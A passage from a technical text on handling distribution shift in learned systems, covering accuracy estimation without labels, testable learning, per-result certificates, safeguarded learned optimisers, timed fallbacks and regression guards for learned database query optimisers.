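When true results are hard to obtain, a developer may try to estimate a model's accuracy from the new inputs alone. Most methods for doing this apply to classifiers, such as a model that predicts whether the learned design will beat the baseline on a given workload. No method can work for every shift, as the two-worlds argument showed, so the value of each depends on how often its assumptions hold.

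Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's accuracy on new data. The developer takes held-out data with known answers and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, the threshold is the level that 100 inputs fall below. If 250 of 1,000 new inputs then fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

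With the better of two confidence measures, the accuracy estimates for newly collected versions of the ImageNet photographs were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for most other methods. The errors were much larger when the new images showed varieties of object missing from the training data, with averages from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four such collections. The method's basic weakness is that a classifier can be confident when it is wrong. Garg and colleagues also show, in a simplified model, that the method overestimates accuracy if the inputs in each class cover a narrower range than before.

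A method from Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, uses several neural networks and comes with a partial check on itself. For each pair of networks, the developer measures how often their answers agree on the old data and on the new data. Neither calculation needs correct answers. After a standard rescaling, the pairs often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the networks' accuracies tend to lie on almost the same line:

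Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the developer estimates a and b from the agreement rates. For small photographs with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues found a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on clear images should therefore have about 81% on foggy ones, compared with 80% from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

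If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the developer knows not to trust the estimate. This happened with images of tumour tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where the estimates were off by about 5 points. But the check can miss bad estimates. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs, the estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, even though the agreement rates lay almost exactly on a line.

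The two lines also match only when the models are neural networks. Baek and colleagues tried random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and several other kinds of model, and the lines had different slopes. They have no full explanation for why neural networks behave this way. A developer can't use the method if the surrogate is a random forest, or to estimate a running time instead of a share of correct answers.

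### Accepting or rejecting with a proof

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan take a more rigorous approach, which they call testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives old inputs with answers and new inputs without them, and must either reject or accept and output a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it outputs must have a small error on the new inputs. The learner must also accept with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, which prevents it from rejecting everything. The approach assumes nothing about the distribution of the new inputs.

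For example, suppose the learned design beats the baseline up to some unknown cut-off size, and the developer's measurements show a win at size 700 and a loss at size 710. Every cut-off consistent with these measurements gives the same prediction for workloads outside that range. The learner therefore counts how many new workloads fall inside it, accepts if there are few, and rejects otherwise.

For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare the averages of the features, and of products of up to k features, on the old and new inputs. If they are close, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the old data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average on the new inputs is close to its average on the old ones. The method also requires the true rule to lie between two polynomials that are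 close to each other on the old data.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from predicting yes-or-no answers to predicting numbers, which could include running times.

| Prediction | Functions covered | Required distribution of the old inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A weighted sum of features compared with a cut-off (a halfspace), or several such conditions at once | Gaussian, or uniform over two-valued features |
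| Yes or no | Decision trees and shallow logical formulas | Uniform over two-valued features |
| A number | Neural networks whose units respond gradually to their inputs | Bounded with a condition on the moments, or with extreme values very rare |

The numerical version also needs a limit on the size of the new results, such as a time-out, because a few enormous running times could distort the average without any sign in the inputs. With bounded inputs, the method is efficient for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, a common type. For deeper networks, the computing time can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

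Klivans and colleagues prove that any method of this kind needs time exponential in the number of features for some simple classes, such as monotone rules, where switching on a feature can change the answer from no to yes but never from yes to no. Learning monotone rules without a shift takes considerably less time. The methods can also be impractical for the classes they do cover, such as halfspaces. Without the assumption that some halfspace fits all the data, the time needed grows roughly as the number of features to the power 1/ε², where ε is the permitted extra error. For 20 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 20¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

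The guarantee still contains λ, the joint error from the Ben-David bound, unless the developer assumes that one rule in the class fits both the old and new data. The usual version limits an accepted classifier's error to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error any rule in the class achieves on the old data. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, observes that this limit is weak even when the data has not changed. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of both old and new inputs, opt is 5% and λ is 10%, so the limit is 15%, three times the error of the best rule.

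Stavropoulos removes opt by training the classifier differently. On the new inputs, the classifier's rate of disagreement with each rule in the class must be at most that rule's error rate on the old data plus ε. The learner can check this without new answers, and the limit in the example falls to 10% plus ε. But the guarantee still depends on λ, which the learner can't observe. In the row-length example with the padding fault, λ is 100%. A learner that considers only cut-offs would accept the new lengths, and its classifier could be wrong on every one of them without violating the guarantee.

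Rejecting the whole set of new workloads is wasteful if only some are unfamiliar. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, let the classifier abstain on individual inputs, at a cost α that is lower than the cost of 1 for an error. Their method considers every rule in the class that fits the old data, and abstains where this most reduces the worst possible loss on the new inputs. If the true rule is in the class, the expected loss per input is at most

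α × (total-variation distance) + 2d × log₂(3n)/n

where n is the number of old inputs, and also of new ones, and d measures the complexity of the class (1 for a single cut-off). With 10,000 of each, an α of 0.1 and a distance of 10%, the limit is 0.013. If the new workloads have nothing in common with the old ones, it rises to 0.103, about the same as the cost of abstaining every time.

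## Checking each result and falling back to a known design

A monitor detects a change only after it has affected some workloads. A developer who can check each result separately doesn't need to know whether anything has changed. Suppose a learned design produces a delivery plan that costs 105, and someone can prove that no plan for these deliveries costs less than 100. The plan then costs at most 5% more than the best possible one, however it was produced. The proof covers only these deliveries, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about the distribution of workloads.

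A lower bound can serve as a certificate, which is evidence that a particular result is correct or close to the best possible, and which can be checked for that result alone. Bin packing has a simple lower bound. If the total size of the items equals 95.2 bins, every packing needs at least 96, so a packing that uses 100 is at most 4.2% above the best. FSW averaged 113% above the lower bound on the benchmark suite, so this calculation would have revealed the problem even to a user who knew nothing about how the rule was made.

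A weak certificate can make a good result look bad. If 100 items of size 51 go into bins of capacity 100, no two fit together, so the best packing uses 100 bins. But the lower bound given by total size divided by capacity is only 51, so the user can't tell from it that the packing is optimal.

### Where certificates exist

Convex optimisation is the easiest case. If the loss f curves upwards by at least m in every direction, then for any answer z

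lowest possible loss ≥ f(z) − ‖gradient of f at z‖² / (2m)

With m = 1 and a gradient of length 0.1, the answer is within 0.005 of the lowest possible loss. The check takes one gradient calculation and works however the optimiser reached z. It has no equivalent for training a neural network, where a small gradient may only mean that the optimiser has stopped at a saddle point.

For circuits and programs, a formal equivalence checker tries to prove that a new design gives the same output as a trusted one on every input. Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many to test, but one proof can cover them all. The developer needs to prove a design only once, but the proof must cover everything that varies in use. For example, a proof that covered only rows of 256 numbers would not have exposed the padding fault in Sarkar's softmax program.

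How far a proof can be trusted also depends on who or what checks it. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, contrasts proofs that a computer verifies line by line with proofs in ordinary language, which reviewers have to read. His system, Algorithmist, uses language-model agents to write ordinary-language proofs and other agents to review them, and he acknowledges that this review can't guarantee correctness. Published proofs can be wrong too. Algorithmist found a three-item counterexample to a 2020 proof about a method for releasing data privately, and a statistical audit then showed that the method's code broke its promised privacy limit.

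Nobody can certify a program's speed on future workloads in this way. Equivalent programs can differ a thousandfold in running time, which also depends on the hardware and on other jobs. However, the developer can monitor the elapsed time during each run and react.

### Learned optimisers with a safeguard

A safeguard checks a run at every step instead of only at the end. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) pairs a learned optimiser with a standard method such as gradient descent. The residual is the distance ‖x − T(x)‖ between the current point x and the point T(x) that the standard method would move to from x, and it is zero only at a solution.

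At each step, the learned optimiser proposes a point y. The safeguard accepts y if the residual there is at most α times a reference value, where α is below 1. Otherwise, the run moves to T(x). In one version, the reference value is initially the residual at the starting point and shrinks by a fixed factor each time the safeguard accepts a proposed point.

For example, suppose α is 0.9, the reference value is 10 and the factor is one half. The limit is then 9, so a proposal with a residual of 8 passes, and the reference value is halved to 5. The limit is now 4.5, so if the next proposal has a residual of 7, it fails and the standard method takes that step. The residual may rise from one step to the next as long as it stays below the limit. Heaton and colleagues allow this because a good learned optimiser sometimes makes an answer worse for a few steps before improving it.

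The run provably approaches the set of solutions if the problem is convex and has a solution, the standard method meets a common condition for convergence, and the residual grows without limit far from the solutions. If learned steps keep passing the test, the reference value shrinks to zero, and so does the residual. If they stop passing, the run continues with the standard method alone, which converges. Under these conditions, the result holds regardless of how the optimiser was trained or which problems it receives.

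In one experiment, Heaton and colleagues tested a safeguard on ALISTA, a learned optimiser for recovering signals whose entries are mostly zero. They trained ALISTA on signals with about 10% non-zero entries, then tested it on signals with about 20%, drawn with a larger variance. ALISTA diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, and the safeguard intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On another task, fitting data with non-negative numbers, the learned optimiser handled the new problems without any intervention from the safeguard.

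The theorem gives no deadline, so, as Sambharya and Stellato point out, it can't replace a guarantee for a fixed number of steps.

### Do safeguards remove the benefit of learning?

Sucker and Ochs object that restricting a learned optimiser's updates makes it perform more like a hand-designed one, and they count safeguards among these restrictions. They blame the reliance on traditional convergence proofs, which don't suit learned optimisers well.

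Some evidence supports them. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, fitted an optimiser on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On the same task, it learned quickly at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. Heaton and colleagues' safeguard prevented the divergence, but over the first 100 steps the safeguarded optimiser was much worse than the learned optimiser alone, though still better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method in this test. On convolutional networks, which the optimiser had never trained, the safeguarded version diverged. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex problems. Vítků and colleagues say that better settings might have prevented the divergence, although their own search found none.

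A different test avoided most of this loss. Vítků and colleagues run the learned optimiser and SGD for ten steps each from the same point, measure both losses on ten new batches of data, and continue from the better result. On the digits, the guarded version did at least as well as either optimiser throughout the run. On a task with two interlocking spirals, it clearly beat both after 50,000 steps. On the convolutional networks, the learned optimiser diverged and the guarded version performed about as well as SGD.

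The objection therefore seems right about unfamiliar problems, where a guarded optimiser may be no better than its fallback, but in these tests the unguarded optimiser diverged. The choice of fallback matters a great deal. Adam often beat the guarded optimiser in the long run when the fallback was SGD without momentum, and using Adam as the fallback improved the results considerably.

Vítků and colleagues compared their guard with a rival's by plotting results per step, which hides some of the computation involved. To advance ten steps, their guard needs about 19 gradient calculations and 20 loss measurements, whereas SGD needs ten gradient calculations. The guard's comparison of losses can also go wrong when the two are nearly equal. On one simple task, the guarded run began to diverge after 20,000 steps, apparently because noisy measurements led the guard to choose the learned optimiser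 too often. Longer trials with more batches fixed this.

### Stopping a slow run

A timer works with any program, convex or not. In the two-workload example, the learned design takes time 1/3 on type A and 4 on type B, while the baseline takes 1 on both. Suppose the developer stops the learned design at time 1/3 and, if it hasn't finished, runs the baseline from the beginning. Type A still takes 1/3, but type B now takes 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 instead of 4. If a share p of the workloads is of type B, the mean time is

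(1 − p) × 1/3 + p × 4/3 = 1/3 + p

| Share of type B | Baseline | Learned design alone | Learned design with time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.17 | 0.83 |
| 67% (exactly 2/3) | 1 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1 | 4.00 | 1.33 |

With the time limit, the learned design is still faster than the baseline at 50% type B, and the break-even share rises from 18% to 67%. The time limit also works for unforeseen types of workload. As long as the baseline takes time 1, no workload can take longer than 4/3.

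Computer scientists study this kind of trade-off under the name "algorithms with predictions". The algorithm receives advice of unknown quality, often from a trained model. Its consistency is how well it performs when the advice is good, and its robustness is how well it performs when the advice is as bad as possible. In the example, the advice is to use the learned design. Following it with no time limit takes 1/3 if the advice is good and 4 if it is bad. Ignoring it always takes 1, and following it with the time limit takes 1/3 or 4/3.

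The limit is harder to choose when good runs vary in length. If half the type A workloads took 0.2 and the other half 0.5, a limit of 0.5 would let them all finish, with a type A mean of 0.35 and an overall worst case of 1.5. A limit of 0.2 would reduce the worst case to 1.2 but cut off half the good runs, raising the type A mean to 0.7.

A developer who doesn't know how long a run should take can alternate between the two designs in short, equal time slices until one finishes. Each workload then takes at most about twice as long as it would with the faster design. In the original example, type A would take 2/3 and type B would take 2, so the mean would be 0.73 if 5% of workloads were type B and 1.33 if 50% were. Knowing the normal running time is therefore useful.

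The method has two main conditions. First, the developer must be able to restart the run from the original input. This may be impossible if the program has already overwritten its data or sent messages to other systems, and in online packing, placements can't be undone. Second, the failure must show up as a delay. Sarkar's faulty softmax program would finish on time with the wrong answer, so the timer would never trigger the fallback.

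A fallback also needs spare time and computing capacity. A controller that must respond within 1 unit of time can't wait 4/3 units. A data centre that had cut its capacity to match the mean of 0.38 would need more than twice that capacity if type B rose to 50%, even though every job would still finish within the limit.

### Guards against slower database queries

Database queries usually meet both conditions. A query optimiser chooses a plan for each query, such as the order in which to combine tables. A bad plan returns the same rows as a good one but can take far longer. Engineers call it a regression when a change makes a query slower than it was under the default plan.

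Average results can hide serious regressions. *Lero* (2023) compares three learned query optimisers with the PostgreSQL database's own optimiser on 146 test queries. The largest slowdown was 246 seconds (5.2%) for Lero and 1,276 seconds (46.5%) for an earlier system, Bao. *RELOAD* (2026) still describes regressions as an obstacle to using learned optimisers in commercial databases, and notes that some systems reduce the risk by narrowing the choice of plans.

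Another protection is to test a new query plan before using it. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) describes systems that run alternative plans offline and store one for future use only if it is faster than the default. The paper calls this a "no-regressions" guarantee, but the test covers only the data at the time, so the stored plan could become slower than the default if the tables later grow.

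Microsoft has put a guard of this kind into production. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which adjusts the query optimiser in SCOPE, the company's system for large data-processing jobs. More than 60% of SCOPE jobs recur with the same operations on new data, so tests on past runs can guide future runs.

SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules, and QO-Advisor switches at most one of them on or off for each job, which makes a harmful change easy to reverse. A learned model suggests the change, and QO-Advisor drops it if the optimiser's estimated cost rises. As far as the testing budget allows, QO-Advisor then runs one job of each remaining kind in a test environment. A second model uses the amount of data read and written in that test to predict the change in processing time, and QO-Advisor adopts the rule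 change only if the model predicts a saving of at least 10%.

The second model is necessary because a single test run is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues relied on measured savings alone, more than 40% of the jobs regressed when rerun a week later. Even with no change to the rules, completion time varied by over 5% across ten runs for more than 90% of jobs. Choosing changes that looked good in one noisy run probably made the regressions worse, as with the useless program changes in the earlier example.

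Microsoft switched QO-Advisor on by default for one production workload in November 2021. In a test on 70 jobs, no job's computing time rose by more than about 15%. This is good evidence that the guard limits regressions, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the next run of a job may have very different data.

The known design can be slow too. *EXPLAIN Yourself! Finding Query Planner Stalls Across DBMSes* (2026) reports that databases sometimes take a long time to choose a query plan, and recommends a fast fallback when planning exceeds a time budget.

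### Sets of complementary designs

A developer can also keep several designs with different strengths and use the best one for each workload. In the two-workload example at 50% type B, always choosing the better of the baseline and the learned design would give a mean of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the time limit. *Bao* (2020) takes a similar approach in databases, choosing among fixed groups of optimiser settings. For every query in one benchmark, at least one group beat PostgreSQL's own plan, so a perfect selector would have caused no regressions on that benchmark, but Bao's selector was not perfect.

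*EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evolves such sets, using a language model to write the rules. On each workload, the system scores a set by its best rule. To choose ten rules, it starts with the one that has the best average score, then repeatedly adds the rule that most improves the set's total score. A rule that is mediocre on average can therefore be chosen if it does well where the others fail.

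The table gives the percentage of extra bins above the lower bound or, for the travelling salesman problem, of extra distance beyond a reference route. The competing sets contain the ten best rules from other systems trained on the same workloads.

| Test | Best competing set of ten | EoH-S set of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, 1,000 items, capacity 200 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Bin packing, 5,000 items, capacity 200 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
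| Bin packing, 10,000 items, capacity 200 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Travelling salesman, 200 cities | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Travelling salesman, 500 cities | 15.7 | 11.1 |

According to the paper's text, EoH-S reduces the excess distance by 50–60% compared with the second-best method, but the paper's table shows reductions of 27% to 49%.

A single specialised rule can come close to the set on workloads that suit it. The published Evolution of Heuristics rule had an excess of 0.44% on sequences of 5,000 items, compared with 0.33% for the set. But on sequences of 200 to 500 items with a capacity of 100, its excess was 12.2%, compared with 6.3% for Best-Fit and 5.2% for the set. The second comparison favours EoH-S, which was trained on those shorter sequences.

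The bin-packing results also depend on a choice that a real user couldn't make, because the items arrive one at a time and nobody knows which of the ten rules is best until the sequence is over. The travelling salesman results don't have this problem, because the user has the whole map and can run all ten rules and measure each route. This takes about ten times as much computing as running one rule.

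When such a comparison is possible, including the baseline in the set ensures the chosen result is never worse than the baseline's. EoH-S doesn't require the set to include the baseline, and it did worse than Best-Fit on the shortest sequences in the RAISE tests.
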